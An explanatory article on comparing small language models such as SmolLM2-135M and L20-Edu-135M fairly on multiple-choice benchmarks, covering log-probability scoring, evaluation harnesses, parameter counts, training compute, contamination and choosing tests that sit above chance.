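# Comparing small language models fairly on commonsense benchmarks

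## Small language models and how a multiple-choice test scores them

A small language model is a neural network that predicts text and can run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. Developers usually rank these models by their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and most results tables include the same four. In HellaSwag, the task is to pick the sensible continuation of a short everyday scene. In PIQA, it is to pick the workable way to do a household job. ARC consists of school science questions, and WinoGrande consists of sentences with a blank to fill with one of two nouns.

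SmolLM2-135M and L20-Edu-135M each have about 135 million parameters. SmolLM2-135M gets 42.1% of HellaSwag right, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* model card. *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) reports 32.4% for L20-Edu-135M, which was trained on one graphics card. These scores alone don't show which model is better, because they come from different software, and a change of software can move a score by more than the almost ten points between them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The programs word the prompt and score the answers differently, and LLaMA-65B got 63.7% in one of them and 48.8% in another.

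Li settled the matter by rerunning SmolLM2-135M with the same software and rule as L20-Edu-135M. It scored 43.0%, so the large gap remains. Smaller gaps are less reliable. SmolLM2-135M leads its predecessor, SmolLM-135M, by 0.9 points on the model card but by only 0.4 in Li's rerun. SmolLM2-135M's own score differs by 0.9 points between the card and the rerun, as much as its entire published lead.

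So the answer depends on exactly which models were tested, how the test presented the questions, how the software turned the models' output into scores, and whether the gap between scores is bigger than the noise.

### Parameters, tokens and base models

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training sets its value. L20-Edu-135M has 134,515,008 of them.

Before the network processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The full list of tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this for each new token.

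Tokenisers differ a good deal, so the same answer can be three tokens for one model and five for another. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) uses the SmolLM2 tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 654-million-parameter model for robots and cars, with a tokeniser vocabulary of about 152,000.

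Training usually has two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. SmolLM2-135M was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and L20-Edu-135M on about 13 billion. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers often train further on instructions and sample replies so that it behaves like an assistant. This second stage can lower scores on commonsense benchmarks. On Hugging Face's model card, the instruction-trained SmolLM2-135M scores 40.9% on HellaSwag and 66.3% on PIQA, compared with 42.1% and 68.4% for the base model.

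The distinction between base and instruction-trained models is not always clear. The released L20-Edu-135M is not strictly a base model, because Li blended two sets of parameters, 87.5% from an instruction-trained version and 12.5% from the base. The blend raised the average over six tests only from 41.4% to 41.5%, so it does not explain the ten-point gap. Yang and colleagues found that more instruction-style text in pretraining can raise a base model's scores, and they deliberately limited it. Another developer might not limit it and would still call the result a base model.

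"Small" has no official definition, but in late 2026 it covers roughly 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 models in *Uncheatable Eval*, and their group below 2 billion includes Falcon-H1-0.5B, Qwen3.5-0.8B, RWKV7-G1J-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B. A model's name is only a rough guide to its size. Going by its name, MiniCPM5-2B, released in September 2026, belongs at the top of the range, but it has 2,516,756,480 parameters, about a quarter more, according to eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests*.

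### From next-token probabilities to a chosen answer

A base model has no built-in way to tick a box. What it does have is a probability for any piece of text as a continuation of any other, and that is enough. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the usual method, which they trace to the 2020 paper on GPT-3:

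1. Append one answer option to the question and run the model on the combined text.
2. Read off the probability of each token in the option, given the question and the option's earlier tokens.
3. Take the logarithm of each probability and add the logarithms up. The sum is the option's log-probability.
4. Do the same for every other option. The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer.

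In symbols, for a question x and an option y made of m tokens:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This example uses invented probabilities and assumes that the tokeniser turns each word into one token. The question is "To stop a door slamming in the wind," and the options are "wedge it open" and "paint it blue".

| Option | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum of logarithms |
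|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedge it open | 0.02 (log −3.912) | 0.50 (log −0.693) | 0.30 (log −1.204) | −5.809 |
| paint it blue | 0.004 (log −5.521) | 0.40 (log −0.916) | 0.05 (log −2.996) | −9.433 |

Probabilities below 1 have negative logarithms, so the higher sum is the one closer to zero. "Wedge it open" has the higher sum, so it counts as the model's choice and the model scores a point. Multiplying the probabilities would rank the answers the same way (0.003 against 0.00008), but the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, a problem that adding logarithms avoids.

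The software calculates the second token's probability as if the first token were already in place, so it computes the chance of "it" after "paint" even though the model gave "paint" a probability of only 0.4%. Both options are improbable, and this imaginary model would almost certainly have produced something else if it had been writing freely. The test records only which of the listed options is more probable.

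Scoring takes little compute because one run of the model yields predictions at every position in the text. Each option therefore needs at most one run, regardless of its length.

Two common variations change the result. Every extra token adds a negative number to the sum, so many tables use a length-normalised score, which divides the sum by the length of the option. Some set-ups print all the options in the question, each labelled with a letter, and score the letters instead of the answer texts.

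### Why developers do not just ask for an answer

Written answers are hard to mark because one correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. A fixed list of options avoids it, and a few lines of code can then mark the answers.

This problem is worse for base models, because pretraining does not reliably teach a model to answer a question once and then stop. A base model may well continue a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. Tan and colleagues argue that this weakness at following instructions can hide a base model's abilities. Their remedy is to drop the questions and measure how well each model predicts newly published text.

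A simpler reason is that the smallest models score near zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the final number has to match, Hugging Face reports 1.4% for SmolLM2-135M and 1.0% for its predecessor. Li's model solved 24 of the 1,319 problems. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, SmolLM2-135M scores 4.1%, slightly below its predecessor's 4.3%. Scores this low are not a sound basis for ranking two models.

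This last reason weakens quickly as models grow. Yang and colleagues report 61.7% on GSM8K for the base version of IronLLM-0.6B and 59.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, with four worked examples in the prompt, so a current base model of 600 million parameters can write out a solution and often get it right. Yang and colleagues still score HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC and WinoGrande by probability. Their results table labels each test "PPL" if it is scored by probability or "Gen" if it is scored on written answers, a practice worth copying.

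A drawback of scoring by probability is that the list of options is itself a hint. Hugging Face's leaderboard article gives the example of a model that assigned the correct letter the highest probability of the four options, although its most probable next token overall was the word "Zygote". The model gets the point if only the four letters are compared, but not if it has to generate the answer. Biderman and colleagues also cite research in which the two methods give different results for the same models. A HellaSwag score is therefore good evidence that a model assigns a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong ones, but much weaker evidence that it could produce a sensible continuation unaided.

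The method also needs access to the model's probabilities. The documentation of EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* lists the chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic as returning text without log-probabilities, so models can't be tested this way through those interfaces. Small models with downloadable parameters don't have this problem, because anyone can run them and read the probabilities.

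### What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is software that does all of this for many tests and models. Biderman and colleagues divide it into a source of questions, a template that turns each question into a prompt, a set of requests to the model, and rules that turn the replies into a score. For HellaSwag, the harness loads 10,042 questions and builds four texts from each, one per option. It sends these 40,168 texts to the model and gets back a log-probability for each option. Then it compares the highest-scoring option for each question with the answer key and divides the number of correct answers by 10,042.

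The harness treats a model and its tokeniser as a single system that takes in text and returns numbers, so the same test can run on models that split text differently. Each score therefore measures the model and tokeniser together, and a faulty tokeniser setting will make the model look bad.

The most widely used harness is lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. It covers more than 60 benchmarks. Version 0.4.13 came out on 31 August 2026, but Li used version 0.4.12 and Bochkov mostly 0.4.10, so comparisons need to give the version number as well as the harness name. Hugging Face has its own harness, lighteval, which produced the scores on the SmolLM2 model card.

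OLMES, introduced by the research institute Ai2 in 2024, is a documented standard that fixes choices such as prompt formatting so that scores from different papers are comparable. Ai2 presents its successor, *olmo-eval* (2026), as a full workbench for people who test a model repeatedly while building it. It attaches a standard error to each score and can compare two models question by question. In olmo-eval, a "task" is a benchmark, a "suite" is a group of tasks, and a "harness" is only the settings for how a task runs, though most people use "harness" to mean the whole program.

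### Chance level

The chance level of a test is the average accuracy of random guessing. With k options per question, it is 1/k, which is 25% for HellaSwag and 50% for PIQA and WinoGrande. For ARC it is almost exactly 25%, because nearly all its questions have four options.

Raw percentages can mislead unless they are compared with chance. SmolLM2-135M's 68.4% on PIQA looks far better than its 42.1% on HellaSwag, but chance is 50% on PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag, so the scores are 18.4 and 17.1 points above chance. Its 51.3% on WinoGrande is only 1.3 points above chance. SmolLM-135M also scores 51.3% there, but similar scores near chance are weak evidence of similar ability, a point Bochkov makes about other tests.

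Points from guessing also distort ratios of scores. In Li's rerun, L20-Edu-135M reaches 75% of SmolLM2-135M's HellaSwag score, but a guesser would get 25 points. Above that level, L20-Edu-135M has 7.4 points and SmolLM2-135M has 18.0, so the ratio is about 41%.

Models can also score below chance. Four older models in the same rerun, including GPT-2 Small, score between 21% and 23% on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The wrong options are meant to sound plausible, so a model that relies on the wording rather than the science can do worse than random guessing.

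A fair comparison starts with choosing models that are similar enough in size and training, and then benchmarks that can tell them apart. The next steps are to choose the prompt and answer format, and then whether to use raw or length-normalised accuracy. The final steps are to run every model in the same software and hardware environment and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

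## Matching the models by size and training

Many results tables group models by the parameter counts in their names, but developers round these counts and differ in what they include. Below about a billion parameters, which of two models is larger can depend on what is counted. Models differ far more in training than in size. Among three models with "135M" in their names, the one with the most training data had about 154 times as much as the one with the least.

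### Counting parameters by hand

SmolLM2-135M and L20-Edu-135M share a design, so one count covers both. Their design has 30 layers and a width of 576, meaning the network represents each token as a list of 576 numbers.

Each layer starts with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention uses four tables of parameters, one each for queries, keys and values, and one to combine the results. A key describes the information available from an earlier token, the model compares the current token's query with those keys, and a value is the information it passes along. The design has 9 query heads of 64 numbers each, for a total of 576, but only 3 key/value heads, so the key and value tables are 192 numbers wide. A feed-forward step follows, using three tables that each connect the 576 numbers to a feed-forward width of 1,536.

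| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query table | 576 × 576 | 331,776 |
| Key table | 576 × 192 | 110,592 |
| Value table | 576 × 192 | 110,592 |
| Attention output table | 576 × 576 | 331,776 |
| Feed-forward tables | 3 × 576 × 1,536 | 2,654,208 |
| Scaling factors | 2 × 576 | 1,152 |
| **One layer** | | **3,540,096** |
| 30 layers | 30 × 3,540,096 | 106,202,880 |
| Embedding table | 49,152 × 576 | 28,311,552 |
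| Final scaling factors | 576 | 576 |
| **Whole model** | | **134,515,008** |

The total agrees to the last digit with the one Li gives for L20-Edu-135M.

The embedding table has one row for each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. This design uses the table at the start to turn tokens into lists of numbers, and again at the end to turn the last list into a score for every possible next token. Many models have a separate table for the second job. Here that would add 28,311,552 parameters, for a total of 162,826,560, and the model would probably be called "163M" even though its layers would be the same.

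Pythia-160M has two embedding tables. EleutherAI's model card for Pythia-70M lists exact counts for the whole Pythia family, and it gives Pythia-160M 162,322,944 parameters, with 85,056,000 outside the embeddings. SmolLM2-135M has about 25% more parameters in its layers, despite the smaller number in its name. Until January 2023, EleutherAI called the same design Pythia-125M, and the card lists OPT-125M and GPT-Neo 125M as having the same architecture and non-embedding count. A table that lists OPT-125M and Pythia-160M therefore compares models that are the same size outside their embeddings.

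Google's Gemma 3 270M is a more extreme case. Lacombe and Kenealy (2025) report in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* that 170 million of its parameters are in the embeddings, because of its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and 100 million are in the layers. On those rounded figures, its layers have slightly fewer parameters than those of SmolLM2-135M, a model nominally half its size.

| Model | Total (millions) | Embeddings (millions) | Everything else (millions) | Embedding share |
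|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4 | 51.5 | 18.9 | 73% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 134.5 | 28.3 | 106.2 | 21% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3 | 77.3 | 85.1 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 | 170 | 100 | 63% |

The problem is smaller for larger models because embeddings make up less of their parameters. Based on the parameter counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), embeddings account for 30% of the 1B model's parameters but only about 5% of the 27B model's language parameters.

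Automatic counts can be wrong too. The web page that hosts the Pythia-70M card displays a size of 95.6 million parameters, 25.2 million more than the card lists. The excess exactly matches the size of six 2,048 × 2,048 tables, one per layer. These are almost certainly the masks that stop attention from using later tokens, and training never changes them.

### Which count to match

Which parameter count to match depends on what is scarce. If memory is the limit, the total is the right count, together with the number of bytes per parameter. SmolLM2-135M takes about 269 MB at the usual two bytes. Hugging Face lists 723.56 MB on the model card, but that looks like a copying mistake, because FriendliAI's copy of the card for the 360M model has the same figure, which fits the larger model. Storing each parameter in about one byte halves the size. Willison (2024), a software developer, links to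 a 138 MB file of an instruction-trained version of SmolLM2-135M. A phone with room for a 135M model at two bytes per parameter has room for a 270M model at one byte, so a comparison for that phone should match file sizes.

Matching models by non-embedding parameters is better for questions about the design of the layers. Looking up a row in the embedding table takes almost no computation, so a huge vocabulary can inflate the total parameter count without adding much processing. The output table does add computation, because the model multiplies by all of it to score the next token. Counting the layers and one table, SmolLM2-135M uses 134.5 million parameters per token and Pythia-160M uses 123.7 million, so SmolLM2-135M is also the larger model on this count.

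There is also a case against leaving embeddings out. Two studies, known as Kaplan and Chinchilla, reached different conclusions about how much to enlarge a model as its training budget grows. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the difference to Kaplan's use of non-embedding counts on small models, where embeddings are a large share of the total, and recommends reporting total parameters. Reporting both counts takes one more column and lets readers choose which to use.

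Mixture-of-experts models need a third count, the number of parameters active for each token. Their layers contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Computation per token depends on the active parameters, but memory depends on the total, because all the experts have to be loaded.

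Matching models by total parameters instead of active computation can reverse a result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 84.7 million parameters and compared it with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The mixture-of-experts model reached a perplexity of 33.93, where lower means better text prediction. This was slightly better than the 34.49 of a dense model with the same active computation, but much worse than the 29.36 of one with the same total parameters. The slight lead is uncertain, since other versions of the mixture-of-experts model scored as high as 34.72. The larger gap is hardly a fair comparison either, because the dense model with the same total parameters did about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token.

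Training length also changes the result. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixture-of-experts models with 10 million active parameters do worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025; not the Li who developed L20-Edu-135M) tested models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. With total parameters and training compute both equal, the mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense ones when about 20% of their parameters were active. But a model that uses less compute per token trains on several times as many tokens for the same total compute, so the researchers had to repeat some of the text to keep the amount of distinct text equal too.

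Measuring speed or battery life directly is safer than inferring it from any of these counts. Some compressed models have half their parameters set to zero and still run no faster, because the hardware multiplies by the zeros anyway. Memory use also grows with the length of the text. The 135M design stores keys and values for every earlier token. At two bytes per number, these take up 189 MB for a text of 8,192 tokens, on top of the 269 MB for the model itself. Benchmark questions are far shorter than that, so a benchmark run won't show this extra memory use.

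### Training tokens and compute

Three models with the same 134.5 million parameters had very different training:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20-Edu-135M | 13 billion | 97 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SmolLM-135M | 600 billion | 4,460 | 4.8 × 10²⁰ |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2 trillion | 14,900 | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

The last column estimates training compute with a common rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

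Li processed about 38,500 tokens per second on one graphics card, so the first 10 billion tokens took about 72 hours. At that speed, 2 trillion tokens would take about 600 days.

All three models were trained well past the point where the same compute would have been better used on a larger model. The Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives about 2.7 billion tokens for a model this size. Developers go further because a small model takes little compute to run, and extra training improves it without changing that. A table that matches models only on size may therefore mostly reflect how much training each one received.

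The rule of thumb is rough, partly because it leaves out the operations used to compare each token with earlier ones. Li and colleagues count these as 4 × width × text length × layers per token. For the 135M design and texts of 2,048 tokens, that adds 142 million operations to the 269 million otherwise needed to run the model. The last 3 billion tokens of L20-Edu-135M's training used texts of 8,192 tokens, which raises the addition to 566 million. Including these operations for both stages, and for training as well as running, brings the model's total compute to about 2.0 × 10¹⁹, nearly twice the figure in the table. The estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. Pythia-160M trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations if only non-embedding parameters are counted and 2.9 × 10²⁰ if all are. Such estimates are good enough to establish a gap of 46 or 154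 times, but not to rank two models whose training compute is within a factor of two.

Token counts also don't measure the quality of the text. Pythia-160M was trained on about 23 times as many tokens as L20-Edu-135M but has a lower average in Li's rerun. Pythia's training text was a general collection of web pages, papers, code and emails, while L20-Edu-135M trained mostly on web pages selected for educational value. This difference could plausibly explain the result, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

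Repeated text helps a model less than new text, and eventually it does harm. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on the same 75 million tokens 100 times. Its prediction error on new text was lowest after 16 passes, or 1.2 billion tokens, and then rose for the rest of the run. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, the error reached a lower minimum, after 28 passes. A good model card gives the number of distinct tokens as well as the total processed, because the total alone would make the full 7.5-billion-token run look better than one stopped at 1.2 billion.

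### Which model is better, and which method is better

Someone picking a model for a phone wants to know which released model is better. They don't care that one developer had a hundred times the budget, so a fair comparison doesn't need to correct for it. The models should match on whatever the phone limits, and the one with the higher score is better. By that standard, SmolLM2-135M beats L20-Edu-135M by a wide margin.

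Released models are weak evidence about which architecture or dataset to use when training a new model, because they differ in many ways at once. SmolLM2-135M and L20-Edu-135M share an architecture and a tokeniser, so the gap between them must come from training. But they differ in training text, number of tokens, training settings and later instruction training, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The other models in Li's table also differ in architecture and tokeniser. Li says that the comparison does not control for architecture, and that dividing scores by token budgets does not measure efficiency.

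To isolate one cause, the developer has to keep everything else equal, including the training text, tokeniser and number of tokens. The tokeniser has to match because a billion tokens from one can be more text than a billion from another. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, which makes them good for studying the effect of size. *The Optimal Architecture for Small Language Models*, a community post, compares architectures at about 70 million parameters. Twelve families, including LLaMA3, Qwen3 and GPT-2, scored within about 2% of each other. Changing the depth and width within one family made a bigger difference, with variants scoring either about 38% or about 32%. Depth and width may therefore matter more than the choice of family, and models with the same parameter count can still differ in both.

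In a larger controlled study, *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning, which makes a small model by removing parts of a big one, works better than training a small model from scratch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters by several methods, and trained the pruned models on another 50 billion tokens. For each pruned model, they also trained a model of the same design from random starting values, once on the same 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. They used the same tokeniser and text source throughout, and searched for a good learning rate for each experiment. The scores are averages over eight tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and both parts of ARC.

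| Pruning method | What it removes | From scratch, 50B tokens | Pruned, 200B + 50B tokens | From scratch, 250B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | parts of every layer | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | parts of every layer | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | layers and parts of layers | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda 2:4 | two of every four parameters | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
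| SparseGPT 2:4 | two of every four parameters | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Wanda | any individual parameters | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | any individual parameters | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

Pruning beats training from scratch on 50 billion tokens by 3.7 to 8.8 points. When the model trained from scratch gets 250 billion tokens, pruning wins in five rows and loses in three, by at most 1.8 points either way. Both comparisons are fair, but the first suits a developer who can download a big model for free, and the second suits one who would have to train that model first.

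Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch catches up with methods that remove whole components, but not with methods that remove individual parameters. The averages fit this only loosely. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which remove whole components, stay ahead of training from scratch, while SparseGPT 2:4, which removes individual parameters, falls slightly behind it. Many of these gaps are about one point, and each setting had one training run.

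Models trained on the same number of tokens can still use different amounts of compute. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training the 8-billion-parameter model and then the pruned one takes about 1.1 × 10²² operations, against 6.8 × 10²¹ for the small model trained on 250 billion tokens. With equal compute, the small model could have trained on about 400 billion tokens, and it might then have won some of the comparisons it narrowly lost to the pruned model.

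The models in the table are bigger than those this comparison covers, but the study includes smaller ones. As Xu and colleagues removed more of the big model, pruning's lead over the 50-billion-token models shrank, and at about 1.5 billion parameters it had nearly vanished. Embeddings may be part of the reason. The smallest model made by removing layers keeps only 2 of the original 32. Those two layers have about 436 million parameters between them, so over a billion of the model's 1.5 billion parameters must be embeddings, and it inherits very little of the rest of the original network.

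Parameter counts can also mislead when a method removes individual parameters. The "4.5 billion" given for these models counts only nonzero parameters. The models keep the shape of the 8-billion-parameter original and ran no faster than it on the Google chips used in the study. Some Nvidia chips can speed up the 2:4 pattern but not the unrestricted one.

The study used one model family and one source of text. It also left out distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the big one's predictions. Developers often combine distillation with pruning, and including it could shift the results in favour of pruning.

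### Base and instruction-trained models in one table

On Hugging Face's model card, instruction training lowers scores most on ARC, where SmolLM2-135M drops from 43.9% to 37.3% and its predecessor, SmolLM-135M, drops from 42.4% to 33.9%. SmolLM2-135M scores higher if both are base models or both are instruction-trained. But comparing the instruction-trained SmolLM2-135M with the base SmolLM-135M would put the older model ahead by 5.1 points.

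This mistake is easy to make because developers often release both versions under nearly the same name. Lacombe and Kenealy describe two such versions of Gemma 3 270M. The table should give the exact name of the tested file. If a developer has released only an instruction-trained version, the table can still include it, labeled as such.

Blends such as L20-Edu-135M need a label too, in this case partly because Li chose the blend from six candidates by their average on the same six tests that the paper reports. This favours a candidate that scored well by chance on those questions. The advantage is tiny here, but it could be much larger for a developer who picks from hundreds of versions, and model cards rarely give the number of versions tried.

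### Test questions in the training data

The questions and answers of these benchmarks are public, and copies end up in text collected from the web. A model trained on them can score well from memory. This is called contamination, and it makes a comparison unfair when one model's training text contains more of the test than another's.

Li searched the last 3 billion tokens of L20-Edu-135M's training text for text that overlapped with test questions. The software flagged any training example that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test question, and removed it if at least 60% of the sequence matched. It removed 23 examples, of which 11 matched ARC-Challenge, 6 matched HellaSwag and 6 matched PIQA. If each example had revealed one answer that the model would otherwise have got wrong, the model's score would have risen by at most 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge and less than 0.1 on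 HellaSwag.

That is reassuring, but only for those 3 billion tokens. Li describes no such check for the first 10 billion, and a search for matching words misses reworded or translated questions. At the same rate, SmolLM2-135M's training text would contain about 15,000 matching examples before any removal. The real number could be much higher or lower because the text came from different sources, but a larger training text is more likely to include test questions. This could account for some of a heavily trained model's lead, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

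Controlled studies reduce the problem of leaked benchmark questions. When Xu and colleagues compare a pruned model with one trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens, the training data for both covers the same text, including any leaked questions. Their 50-billion-token comparison doesn't control for leaks in this way, because the pruned model may retain answers from the other 200 billion tokens.

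For released models, a table can at most report what checks each developer made for test questions in the training data. "No check reported" is a useful entry, but it does not mean the data is free of test questions. Anyone can search public training text for them, which is a good reason to include at least a few models with open training data.

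## Choosing benchmarks that can separate small models

Nine tests often appear in results tables for small models. Some clearly separate models of around 100 million parameters. On others, models of that size do no better than guessing, so their ranking is mostly luck.

| Test | What each question contains | Options | Chance level | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The start of an everyday scene or how-to article, to continue | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
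| PIQA | A practical goal and two ways to reach it | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
| WinoGrande | A sentence with a blank and two names or nouns to fill it | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |
| ARC-Easy | An easier school science question | nearly always 4 | 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | A harder school science question | nearly always 4 | 25% | 1,172 |
| OpenBookQA | A question that combines a science fact with everyday knowledge | 4 | 25% | 500 |
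| Social IQA | A social situation and a question about motives or reactions | 3 | 33.3% | 1,954 |
| CommonsenseQA | A question about everyday things and places | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |
| BoolQ | A passage and a yes/no question about it | 2 | 50% | 3,270 |

Developers use the official test questions for ARC and OpenBookQA. For the other six benchmarks, they normally use the validation questions, because the creators kept the test answers private.

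Here is one question from each of three tests, with the correct option in bold and the ARC-Challenge question slightly reworded:

| Test | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog. The dog is running around trying to avoid a bath. She… | rinses the bucket off with soap and blow dry the dog's head / uses a hose to keep it from getting soapy / **gets the dog wet, then it runs away again** / gets into a bath tub with the dog |
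| WinoGrande | Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases. | Sarah / **Maria** |
| ARC-Challenge | George rubs his hands together to warm them up fast. What should his palms be like to create as much heat as possible? | **dry palms** / wet palms / palms covered with oil / palms covered with lotion |

Many results tables list ARC under commonsense, although the question about George is about friction. *Muir* (Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer, 2026) includes OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC in a "commonsense" average. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) classes ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA as tests of knowledge. The grouping matters when models were trained on different text. L20-Edu-135M trained mostly on educational web pages, which probably help more with ARC than with HellaSwag, so a "commonsense" average that includes a lot of science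 will make a model like that look better at commonsense than it is.

### Distance from chance

A test can't rank models that are all guessing, so the simplest check is how far their scores are above chance. Gangavarapu and colleagues' results are useful for this because they trained five model designs at each of four sizes, all on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. This table gives the five designs' lowest and highest scores on each test at the smallest and largest sizes. The HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge scores are length-normalised and the others are raw.

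| Test | Chance level | 166M models | 1.34B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 54.9–56.6% | 70.7–73.2% |
| PIQA | 50% | 63.9–66.4% | 71.3–73.6% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 36.0–38.2% | 57.0–59.5% |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.4–39.0% | 39.9–42.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 25.9–27.8% | 36.6–41.1% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.3–52.0% | 57.9–59.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 20.2–21.8% | 28.4–33.6% |

At 166 million parameters, scores on ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag are safely above chance, but WinoGrande scores are not. The best of the five models scores 52.0% on WinoGrande, and random guessing on its 1,267 questions would do at least that well about one time in twelve. With five random guessers, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would score that high. ARC-Challenge is only slightly better. On OpenBookQA, all five models score below chance, and eight questions separate the highest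 from the lowest.

At 1.34 billion parameters, all the scores are above chance. When models become eight times bigger to reach this size, the average HellaSwag score rises by 21 points but the average Social IQA score rises by only 3, so Social IQA is unlikely to separate two models of the same size.

### Distance from the majority answer

The baseline for BoolQ should be 62.2% rather than 50%, because a program can score that much by answering "yes" to every question without using the passage. Gangavarapu and colleagues give BoolQ scores for all 20 of their models. All 20 score above 50%, but only two score above 62.2%. GDN-2, one of the five designs, does no better at 1.34 billion parameters (53.3%) than at 166 million (53.5%).

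BoolQ scores are also unstable. Small models tend to give "yes" and "no" almost equal probabilities, so a slight shift towards one changes hundreds of answers at once. Citing earlier research, Gangavarapu and colleagues report that scores swing by 5 to 8 points, or roughly 160 to 260 questions, between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). These swings are unrelated to how well the model predicts new text. Heineman and colleagues also single out BoolQ for scores that jump between checkpoints, even though it has enough questions to look precise.

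For these reasons, Gangavarapu and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main average and put it in an appendix. This changes the ranking. At 1.34 billion parameters, the full version of Muir, the design they propose, has the highest average of the five over eight tests. With BoolQ included, it drops to third, and the ordinary transformer overtakes GDN-2. Leaving BoolQ out is well justified, but a less careful developer could find a reason to drop any test their model did badly on. It is safer to choose the tests before running the models, or to publish the average both ways, as Gangavarapu and colleagues did.

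### Steady improvement during training

Scores on a useful test should rise as a model trains. A common check is the Spearman correlation between score and training step, which compares the checkpoints' order in time with their order by score. It is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before and near 0 if the scores show no overall trend. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a compact Hindi model, keeps only tests with a high correlation and little noise, including HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and ARC. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) applies the same check to Portuguese tests, using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Only three tests, all based on Brazilian exams, had a correlation above 0.8 and reasonably low noise.

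Both papers also use a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the average score divided by its standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average). This ratio is misleading by itself. If a model's score stays at 25% throughout training, the standard deviation is tiny and the ratio is huge, even though the test has measured nothing.

Heineman and colleagues define the ratio in a way that suits comparisons between models:

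- Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints, divided by their average.

Suppose a group of models scores between 34% and 40%, with an average of 37%. The signal is 6/37, or 0.162. Suppose also that the last five checkpoints of one model score 36.8%, 37.2%, 36.9%, 37.3% and 37.0%. Their standard deviation is 0.21 points, so the noise is 0.21/37, or 0.0056. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 29. If the checkpoints varied ten times as much, the ratio would be 2.9, and chance would put many pairs of models in the wrong order.

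Heineman and colleagues tested whether rankings of small models hold for larger ones. They used models of several sizes trained on 25 different datasets. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

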